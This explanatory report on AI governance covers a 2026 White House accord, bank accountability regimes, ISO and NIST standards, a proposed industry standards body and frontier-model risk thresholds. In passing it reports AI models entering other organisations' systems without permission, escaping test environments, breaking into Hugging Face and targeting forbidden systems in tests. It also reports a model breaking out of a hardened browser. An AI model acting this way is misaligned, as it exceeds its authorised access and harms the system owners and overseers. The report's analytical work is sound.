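Findings about banks may not apply to AI developers. A bank's risk officer has decades of data on bad loans and can estimate what most mistakes would cost. A risk officer at an AI developer must judge harms that may never have happened before, using tests whose link to those harms is uncertain. The study also measured losses to the companies and their shareholders, who had a strong incentive to reduce them, whereas much of the harm from an AI model would fall on other people. A powerful risk officer might protect the developer's finances well but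 do little to protect those people.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six AI companies promised to divide responsibility in a way that resembles the three lines model. The agreement is known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. The document itself is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Trump signed it with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of the other five companies: Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX.

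The companies had reported recent failures. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and Meta had reported that models reached beyond their test environment.

The accord sets out four layers of "controls and audits" but originally had no deadlines. On December 3, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on the dates in this table. The table also shows each layer's nearest equivalent in the three lines model.

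| Layer | What each company promised | Nearest equivalent | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and ensure they don't hack other systems | Operational teams | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Empowered internal team | Ensure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Risk specialists or internal audit | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
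| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | None, as outside auditors are not one of the three lines | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the work, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that problems are fixed | Directors | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The internal team is the hardest part to match because its task of checking the controls could belong to either risk specialists or internal audit. The board committee is supposed to hear from "internal and external auditors", which suggests that the team is meant to be internal audit. If so, it ought to report to the directors and be independent of the managers whose controls it checks. But the accord only requires the company to "empower" the team, so the company could apparently put it under the executive who runs the controls. If the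 team also advises on those controls, nobody inside the company is left to check its advice.

No layer has a named risk owner either. The tasks belong to companies, teams and committees, so a company could keep every promise without making any individual answerable for a risk such as models hacking other systems.

The order of the deadlines is also awkward. Auditors need criteria to audit against, but the companies may hire them a month before the companies' own minimum standards are due. A board committee that meets in January to review compliance may have very little to review. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that companies "will aim" to hold that meeting. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that there is no deadline for putting the safeguards fully into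 practice. Nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor.

A company that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the task force that agreed the dates has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). The signatories wrote that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and promised to follow them regardless.

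Supporters see the accord as proof that companies will take responsibility without being forced to. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called the accord only "a start", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, which generally favours light regulation, writes in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the accord is a positive step in many ways but leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

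Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, raises the main objection in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), where he argues that the companies remain free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of Congress, welcomed the outside auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Sacks has argued that existing laws would punish companies that neglect security, but safety advocates answer that those laws apply only after harm has occurred.

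Wheeler's objection is strong because each company writes its own minimum standards, hires its own auditor and appoints its own directors to the committee. People also disagree about how independent such an auditor can be. Khanna's proposal would fix part of this by giving someone outside the company the bad news. The deadlines still improve on the September text. In February 2027, anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is and whether its committee has met, and a refusal to answer would be informative.

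### Making bankers answer by name

The Parliamentary Commission wanted British banks to attach responsibilities to individuals. The result was the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began for banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms.

Under this regime, a regulator must approve senior managers before they take up their posts. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of who is responsible for what, so that gaps are visible before anything goes wrong. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for the part of the business where the breach happened, but they must show that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament had at first put the burden of proof on the manager, but the government removed this provision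 before it took effect.

A failed IT project at the bank TSB shows how the regime works in practice. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new system, and many customers then had trouble reaching their money for weeks. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' safety, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure that the supplier was ready to run the system. The bank itself had already paid £48.65 million in fines. A hospital director who accepts a vendor's word that a sepsis tool works would be in a similar position, but would not face a regulator of this kind.

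Evidence on the regime's wider effects is favourable but weak. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. But these firms were answering their own regulator, and the survey had no comparison group of banks outside the regime. Penalties against senior managers have been rare, which could mean that managers are taking more care or that cases are hard to prove.

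The regime also costs money, and in July 2025 the UK government proposed reforms that would eventually halve its administrative burden. The regime has no separate post for AI, so responsibility for a bank's AI systems tends to fall to the executives in charge of technology or risk. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority, the other main regulator, to explain more clearly what it expects of senior managers when their firms use AI.

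### AI officers in US federal agencies

Each US federal agency must name a chief AI officer. The Biden administration introduced this requirement in March 2024, and the Trump administration kept it in April 2025 when it replaced the rules with M-25-21, a memorandum from the White House budget office. The largest agencies must also convene an AI governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary or someone of equivalent rank, with members from areas such as IT, cybersecurity and budget.

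The memorandum's strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for these systems, including testing before use, an assessment of likely effects, continued monitoring and human oversight. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply. But its chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for example if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work.

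This gives the officer real authority, but the same person is also supposed to promote AI. The White House described chief AI officers in 2025 as "change agents and AI advocates". The three lines model would separate that role from deciding when a risky system may skip a safeguard. The governance board could provide some of the missing scrutiny if its members see the waivers and don't treat the officer as the only one who understands AI.

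Audits from before the 2025 memorandum suggest that agencies found it easier to appoint people to oversee AI than to keep track of how they used it. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency lists of AI uses it had reviewed. An agency can't assign an owner to a system it doesn't know it has. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department had appointed a chief AI officer and set up several working groups, but still needed better processes for tracking its AI and ensuring that its use followed the rules.

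## Setting standards: from principle to testable requirement

Appointing a risk owner does little if nobody has written down what the owner must achieve. Most organisations begin with a principle. The fictional hospital group's principle, that AI must be safe for patients, is uncontroversial but impossible to check.

### Five steps from principle to evidence

A governing body can turn a principle into something checkable in five steps. It states the principle, writes a policy, sets a measurable requirement, chooses controls that make the requirement likely to be met, and decides what evidence will show that the controls work.

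The policy sets out who may do what. At the hospital, no ward may use a tool that warns of illness until the AI committee has approved it, and the medical director may withdraw the tool at any time. A manager who switches on the sepsis tool without approval has clearly broken a rule. But the policy doesn't give the committee criteria for approving or rejecting a tool.

The measurable requirement is that the tool catches at least 80% of sepsis cases among our own patients, re-measured every quarter. The choice of 80% rather than 90% depends on how much harm the group will accept, but the rest of the wording matters as much as the number. "Sepsis cases" needs a fixed clinical definition that analysts apply to all patients' records. If they counted only the cases that someone noticed at the time, they would leave out many of the missed ones. "Catches" has to mean that the alert came before staff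 began treatment, since the nurse learns nothing new from a later alert.

The phrase "among our own patients" is needed because a vendor's figures come from other hospitals. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested a sepsis model made by Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model caught only a third of the cases, and its overall accuracy was well below what Epic had reported.

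A tool could meet this requirement by flagging every patient, which would catch 100% of cases. The committee therefore also requires that at least one in five alerts be for a patient who has sepsis.

The next two steps attach a control and a record to each part of the standard.

| Part of the standard | Control | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts come before treatment starts | The tool stays off on any ward where laboratory results arrive late | Time-stamped log of results and alerts |
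| The tool catches at least 80% of cases | The medical director returns a ward to manual screening if it falls short | Review of patient records, including patients who never triggered an alert |
| The figure comes from our own patients | The IT department tests each new version on the group's past records before any ward uses it | Signed test report for each hospital and version |
| The quality office re-measures every quarter | A fixed calendar, with an extra measurement after each software update | Dated report to the AI committee |
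| A nurse examines every flagged patient | The software keeps an alert open until a nurse records an examination | Log of who closed each alert and when |

A record can show that a control exists without showing that it works. The log may show that a nurse closed an alert at 3:10, but a busy nurse can close alerts first and examine patients later, or never. The quality office should therefore compare a sample of closed alerts with the pulse and temperature readings from the same minutes. If there are no fresh readings, the control has failed.

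A requirement also captures less than the principle behind it. A tool that catches 85% of cases overall might catch only half of those that follow surgery. It would meet the requirement, but few people would call it safe for surgical patients. Whenever the committee revises the number, it ought to reread the original principle and ask which patients the number leaves out.

### ISO/IEC 42001

Outside organisations have already written much of what a governing body needs, in documents also called standards. The best-known one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI. Both developers and deployers can use it.

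Senior managers must adopt an AI policy, set objectives and assign responsibilities. The organisation must assess its AI risks and decide how to treat them. It must separately assess how its systems could affect individuals and society. It must also carry out internal audits and management reviews at planned intervals and correct whatever they find. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, event logs and suppliers. An organisation can leave some out, but it must explain why in writing.

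Companies seeking certification hire a certification body, since ISO doesn't certify companies itself. The certification body first reads the company's documents, then visits to check whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter visit each year. Companies including Anthropic hold certificates for the current edition of the standard, ISO/IEC 42001:2023. ISO published its rules for certification bodies, ISO/IEC 42006, only in July 2025, so the earliest certificates came from auditors who had no AI-specific rules to follow.

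### The Govern function of the NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions. Map identifies a system's context and risks, Measure assesses those risks, Manage deals with them, and Govern puts in place the people and rules that the other three rely on.

Govern consists of 19 outcomes in six groups. Several describe what a governing body would have to arrange. Under these, the organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems, which many US agencies had failed to do accurately. It matches its effort to its risk tolerance, documents who is responsible for what, and plans how to retire systems safely. Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. Other outcomes cover training, a culture in which staff speak up, feedback from outside the organisation,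 and what to do when a supplier's AI fails.

The NIST framework is voluntary, and NIST offers no certificate for following it. Many of its outcomes are also too general to count as standards in the strict sense, so a governing body still has to write its own requirements for meeting them. The framework can still have legal weight. A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 gives companies a defence if they substantially comply with NIST's guidance or a similar framework.

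The text of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is subject to political pressure. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This instruction affects Govern, the part of the framework that governing bodies use most, because one of its six groups deals largely with the diversity of the teams that manage AI risk.

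### What a certificate for a process does not show

ISO/IEC 42001 and the Govern function deal with an organisation's process, while the hospital's 80% requirement deals with a system's performance. People easily confuse the two because a vendor can use the word "certified" in its marketing for either.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum performance level for any AI system. A vendor whose sepsis tool misses half of all cases could be certified if it measured and recorded the misses and accepted them under its own criteria. The certificate may also cover only part of the company, so a buyer should check which products and offices it names. Auditors see only a sample of the work on the days they visit.

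Medical device certification set a bad precedent. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland was approving its quality system. The company hid the silicone before announced visits. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier did not have to make surprise inspections or test the implants unless it had evidence that something might be wrong.

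A process certificate still has some value to the hospital, because a test result describes only one version of the tool on one set of patients, and the vendor will change the tool. A vendor with a working management system is more likely to notice when an update makes the tool worse and to tell its customers. The hospital should ask for the certificate and then run its own test.

### How committees write standards

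ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country, such as the British Standards Institution. These bodies nominate experts to the committees that draft standards. Many of these experts work for companies or consultancies, which pay for their time. University researchers and patients' groups can usually join through a national body too, but may struggle to fund years of meetings.

The committee sends each draft to the national bodies, then collects and works through their comments. It aims for consensus, which ISO defines as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition on important points from any major interest. At the main voting stage, two-thirds of the countries participating in the committee must approve the draft, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against it. The whole process typically takes about three years.

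The need for consensus helps to explain why process standards came first. A carmaker and a cloud company can both accept a requirement that an organisation define its own risk criteria, but they would probably never agree on a maximum error rate. When a committee can't agree on a number, it tends to leave the choice to whoever uses the standard. The resulting standard applies almost anywhere, but the hospital's AI committee still has to decide what error rate to accept.

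### The European standards

The EU tried to use the same kind of procedure to produce more specific standards. The AI Act sets only general requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. For example, a system must have "an appropriate level of accuracy". European standards are supposed to explain what this means in practice. Once the European Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company following it meets the requirements it covers.

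In May 2023, the European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the EU's AI Act by April 2025. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Existing ISO documents were not enough on their own. The Commission's researchers pointed out in 2024 that the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas ISO's management standards tend to start from risks to an organisation's objectives.

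CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. The first of the main drafts, on quality management, did not reach public consultation until October 2025. That month, the two organisations adopted emergency measures. Small groups would finish the most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its consultation vote could be published without the usual final vote. The new target was the last quarter of 2026, which ends this month. Publication alone won't give companies legal certainty, because the Commission must still assess and list each standard.

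Most of the law's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. Because the standards were not ready, the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's Parliament and governments agreed to move the date to December 2027 for most of these systems and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

The committee was late partly because it started work before lawmakers had finished the Act. It also had to write testable requirements about fundamental rights, a subject on which engineers have little experience and no agreed measurements. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that just over half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. Those companies benefit from later deadlines, which is a reason to watch them, but volunteers seeking consensus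 on an unfamiliar subject would probably have been late anyway.

The EU moved faster with a different procedure for general-purpose models. It appointed independent experts to draft the AI Act's code of practice and asked companies and other groups for comments. The experts didn't need national delegations to agree on the wording, and they published the code in July 2025, less than a year after starting.

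### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the largest AI developers now want a standards body that works as quickly as they do. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, made the public proposal in July 2026. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he suggested that the United States set up a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms under federal supervision.

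Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive researchers and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain levels would count as "frontier". At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market.

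Hassabis wanted the tests updated perhaps every quarter. Developers would help write the early ones, but the body should eventually create its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. If the situation became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea and that David Sacks, who generally opposes licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation. The Trump administration considered a version under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

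After a draft executive order stalled, the companies went ahead alone. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the body would have no government oversight. It is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

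In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 relays The Information's report that SAFA would support outside testing before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also spell out what developers must do to keep the voluntary promises they have already made, and decide who is qualified to audit them. Spelling out the promises is the task closest to the hospital's five steps, since a promise to "maintain strong security" would have to become a list of controls that someone can check for.

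The working group had not agreed whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, though some members of the group doubt that it has enough resources. Membership was also undecided. The group did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, but their later models could qualify.

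The people being considered for senior posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former adviser to Trump on AI, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, but the group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Paul Christiano was a candidate for scientific adviser. He sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, so he would be helping to write standards for a company he already oversees.

At the end of September, SAFA was still a plan. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, and that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. The White House accord was signed the day after that article appeared, and its signatories may well choose their outside auditors before SAFA has decided what makes an auditor qualified.

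Amodei has also asked for legislation. The essay that announced Anthropic's training delay outlines a possible law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing for the most advanced AI.

### Where FINRA gets its power

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that charges its members fees, like a trade association, but its authority comes from federal law. In 1938, Congress allowed associations of brokers to register with the SEC and regulate their own members. Today, nearly every firm that buys and sells securities for the public must belong to FINRA, so a firm that it expels usually can't stay in that business.

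FINRA can therefore demand records, fine firms and bar individuals from the industry. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can change them. Firms can appeal FINRA's penalties to the SEC, which can also remove FINRA's officers or cancel its registration. In a 2024 case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably can't expel a firm until the SEC has had a chance to review the decision, because the Constitution limits how much power a private body may hold without supervision.

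SAFA would have none of this backing. A developer could refuse to join, or leave when a standard became expensive. SAFA couldn't demand documents from an outsider or keep a dangerous model off the market, and no agency could step in if its rules were too weak. Antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors, might also restrict it. Courts have given self-regulators under the SEC some protection from antitrust lawsuits, but three rivals that agreed to delay their products could not count on the same treatment. This makes the slowdown Hassabis mentioned especially hard for a purely private body.

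SAFA would still have some influence. Members could sign contracts that bind them to its standards, and large customers could refuse to buy from developers that ignore them. A developer that broke SAFA's standards might also face a fine under California's SB 53, but only if it had promised in its safety framework to follow them.

Creating a true equivalent of FINRA would probably require Congress to act. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency that Congress has explicitly authorized to delegate power to self-regulators and supervise them, and its expertise is in finance.

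### Would companies write weak standards for themselves?

The case against SAFA starts with its founders' incentives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race that Amodei wanted to slow. A company in the lead gains from rules that are harder for its rivals to meet. Leading companies could therefore write standards that constrain them little but are strict enough to keep others out. 李 reports that some people in the industry already worry about others being kept out, especially developers of open models.

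Critics can also point to FINRA's record. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but according to an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting that Kahn cites, it applied the label to no firm in the first year. SLCG thought at least 13 firms qualified. It advises lawyers in securities disputes, so it isn't neutral, but it based its count on public records. FINRA has a federal agency supervising it, so it is hard to see why a body with similar funding and no supervisor would be tougher.

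Supporters of industry standards reply that nobody outside the industry knows enough or can move fast enough to write them. Developers see their models months before outsiders do and know which tests have become too easy. A three-year procedure at ISO would produce tests for models that no longer matter. The US government has also struggled to keep its own experts. The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had worked for Anthropic.

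This reply makes a convincing case for letting companies help write the tests, but a much less convincing one for letting them set the pass mark. The EU's code of practice shows that independent experts can work quickly if they consult companies without needing their consent. The AI committee should ask the sepsis tool's vendor what the software can measure, since the vendor knows this better than any nurse, but it should not let the vendor decide how many missed cases are acceptable.

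Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now leads a safety research organisation, accepts the practical argument for starting with voluntary standards. But he told Kahn's readers that a precise plan for making them mandatory is missing, and so are independent audits of whether companies meet them. Hassabis's original essay at least outlined such a plan, under which models would eventually have to pass the tests to enter the US market, but SAFA's founders can impose that condition only on themselves.

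## Setting thresholds: how much risk is acceptable

Whoever sets a pass mark also decides how much harm to accept. The fictional hospital group requires its sepsis tool to catch at least 80% of cases, so it accepts that the tool may miss the rest. On a ward with 50 cases a year, up to ten patients would have to rely on a nurse or doctor to notice their sepsis in time. The AI committee can at least compare that number with how many cases staff missed before the group bought the tool.

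A developer whose model might help someone attack a power grid has no past disasters of this kind to count, so it has to set a limit on harm first and work back to something it can test.

### From a risk tolerance to a control

The governing body starts with its risk tolerance. It works out which capabilities would push a model's risk past that limit, and uses them to define a capability threshold. It then needs an indicator, usually a test score, to tell whether a model has reached the threshold, and it decides how well the controls must work once one has.

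Campos and colleagues, whose Cybench rule tied a test score to a level of security, want developers to measure the controls as well as the model. Once a model reaches the threshold score, for example, a filter might have to block at least a given share of harmful requests. The developer's risk tolerance determines how effective the controls must be at a given level of capability, so a developer that has set its tolerance and knows how well its filter works can calculate the most capable model it may release. Campos and colleagues note that few controls exist for the gravest risks, so a developer may have to limit the model's capabilities instead.

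Connecting a test score to real-world harm is the hard part. To do this, a developer needs a risk model, which breaks an attack into steps and estimates how likely each one is. Campos and colleagues suggest filling gaps in the data with a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates, see one another's answers and revise their own. The developer might ask which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large American company by ten percentage points.

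Other industries have numerical limits on acceptable risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once per billion flight hours. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), treated the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if it was estimated at more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

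Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance for AI too, through a democratic process, and that developers should publish their own until then. One practical reason to prefer a regulator is that developers' risks add up. If ten developers each accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, the public faces a combined chance of about 1 in 1,000 a year, which no one has decided is acceptable.

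### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer's governing body accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a catastrophic cyberattack aided by its model. It expects 20 attempts a year, and its safeguards let 1% of them through. If p is the probability that an attempt succeeds once it has got through, then

20 × 0.01 × p ≤ 0.0001

so p can be at most 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. Strictly speaking, the left-hand side is the expected number of successful attacks a year, but at such low odds this is almost the same as the chance of at least one.

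| Attempts a year | Share that gets through | Highest acceptable p |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1 in 200 |
| 20 | 1% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 200 | 1% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 1 in 200 |

The number of attempts is probably the least reliable figure, because it depends on the plans of people the developer doesn't know. If there are 200 attempts rather than 20, the limit on p becomes ten times stricter. A model that only just met the old limit would then carry ten times the risk the body agreed to.

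The 1% may also understate how many attackers get through. Suppose it is the chance that a single request gets past the filter, and each attacker rewords the request 50 times. If the tries are independent, about 39% of attackers will get through, and the limit on p drops to roughly 1 in 79,000. A developer that reports how often its filter fails should therefore specify whether it is counting requests or attackers.

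The body can't measure an attacker's chance of success directly, so it needs a test. Its experts might judge that a model that completes 60% of a set of hacking exercises would give an attacker a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. The body could then set its threshold at 50%, in case the experts are too optimistic. If the next model scores 70%, the body must either improve the safeguards until far fewer attempts get through or withhold the model.

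The result could be off by more than a factor of ten. The calculation is still worth doing because the body has to write down guesses it would otherwise make silently, so someone who thinks 20 attempts is far too low can object.

### Four kinds of threshold

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares thresholds on risk with thresholds on capability. Risk thresholds are more principled because they limit what people actually care about, but developers can't yet estimate risk reliably. The paper recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Governing bodies also use thresholds on computing power and on observed incidents.

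| Threshold on | What it measures | How easy it is to apply | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | Hard, because it needs estimates of attackers, controls and damage | A wrong guess can shift the answer tenfold or more |
| Capability | What a model can do | Moderate, because it needs good tests and expert judgement | The link from capability to harm may be wrong |
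| Computing power | Operations used to train a model | Easy, even before training starts | Efficient models can be dangerous while staying below it |
| Incidents | Harm or near misses that have occurred | Easy if people report them | It may trigger action only after the damage |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A developer can estimate the number of operations from its training plan, without testing the model for dangerous capabilities.

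But the amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens. By that rule, the training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. In January 2025, the company used V3 to build R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best released reasoning model at the time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using computing power only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

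Incident thresholds work for the hospital, where missed sepsis cases are common enough to count. They are nearly useless for checking whether the risk of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 a year. Even if the risk were a hundred times higher, there would still be about a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe.

Near misses are more informative. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI then made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its most capable models. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. A developer could commit to this kind of response before a near miss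 happens.

The recommendation to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds seems right, but developers have mostly not set risk thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't set a maximum probability for such harm. Outsiders can't tell whether the company would accept a 1 in 100 chance of it or only 1 in a million.

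### Three developers' thresholds for automated AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. They worry that faster progress could produce dangerous capabilities before anyone has built controls for them. Cybersecurity thresholds are harder to compare, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no separate one and the US government's is classified.

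The table uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which the company still listed as current on December 2, 2026. OpenAI's thresholds come from its April 2025 framework, which it does not appear to have replaced. Google DeepMind's come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Developer and level | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, systematic alignment tests and outside review of its risk reports |
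| OpenAI, High | The model is worth a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" for every researcher | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use has made AI progress substantially faster, for example twice the 2020–2024 rate | Security against theft by capable criminals and insiders, and a review of the safety argument before wide use |
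| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same review, with security against most state hackers |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind would both act when progress roughly doubles in speed, while OpenAI's strictest level requires a fivefold speed-up. This gap is bigger than it sounds because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a ninefold increase in "effective scaleup", which combines extra computing power with better algorithms. Fitting two years' progress into one would therefore mean an 81-fold increase (9²), and fitting in five years' progress would mean an increase of about 59,000-fold (9⁵).

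OpenAI's threshold has the firmest consequence but may come too late. The company calls the fivefold speed-up a lagging indicator, since progress must stay that fast for months before it counts. Anthropic's threshold covers expected as well as observed progress, so it can take effect earlier. However, Anthropic presents the security it considers adequate at this point, roughly enough to stop most state hackers, as a recommendation for the whole industry. For itself, it promises only research projects aimed at reaching very high security.

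### What happened when models reached a threshold

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said of its upcoming model Astra that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches the Critical cyber level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal.

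OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, describes the evidence that led the company to conclude that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen those flaws during training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI had to use its judgement in reaching its conclusion, because the threshold doesn't define how many systems count as "many".

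The required response was to halt further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The company took milder steps. It had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back larger training runs for longer but restarted the biggest on August 28. Four days later, it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

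Astra's safeguards were substantial. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went after forbidden targets 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI did not write the Critical standard until a model was about to need it, then decided what the standard should be and whether Astra met it within the same few weeks. A company in that position is tempted to set the standard at whatever it can achieve by the launch date.

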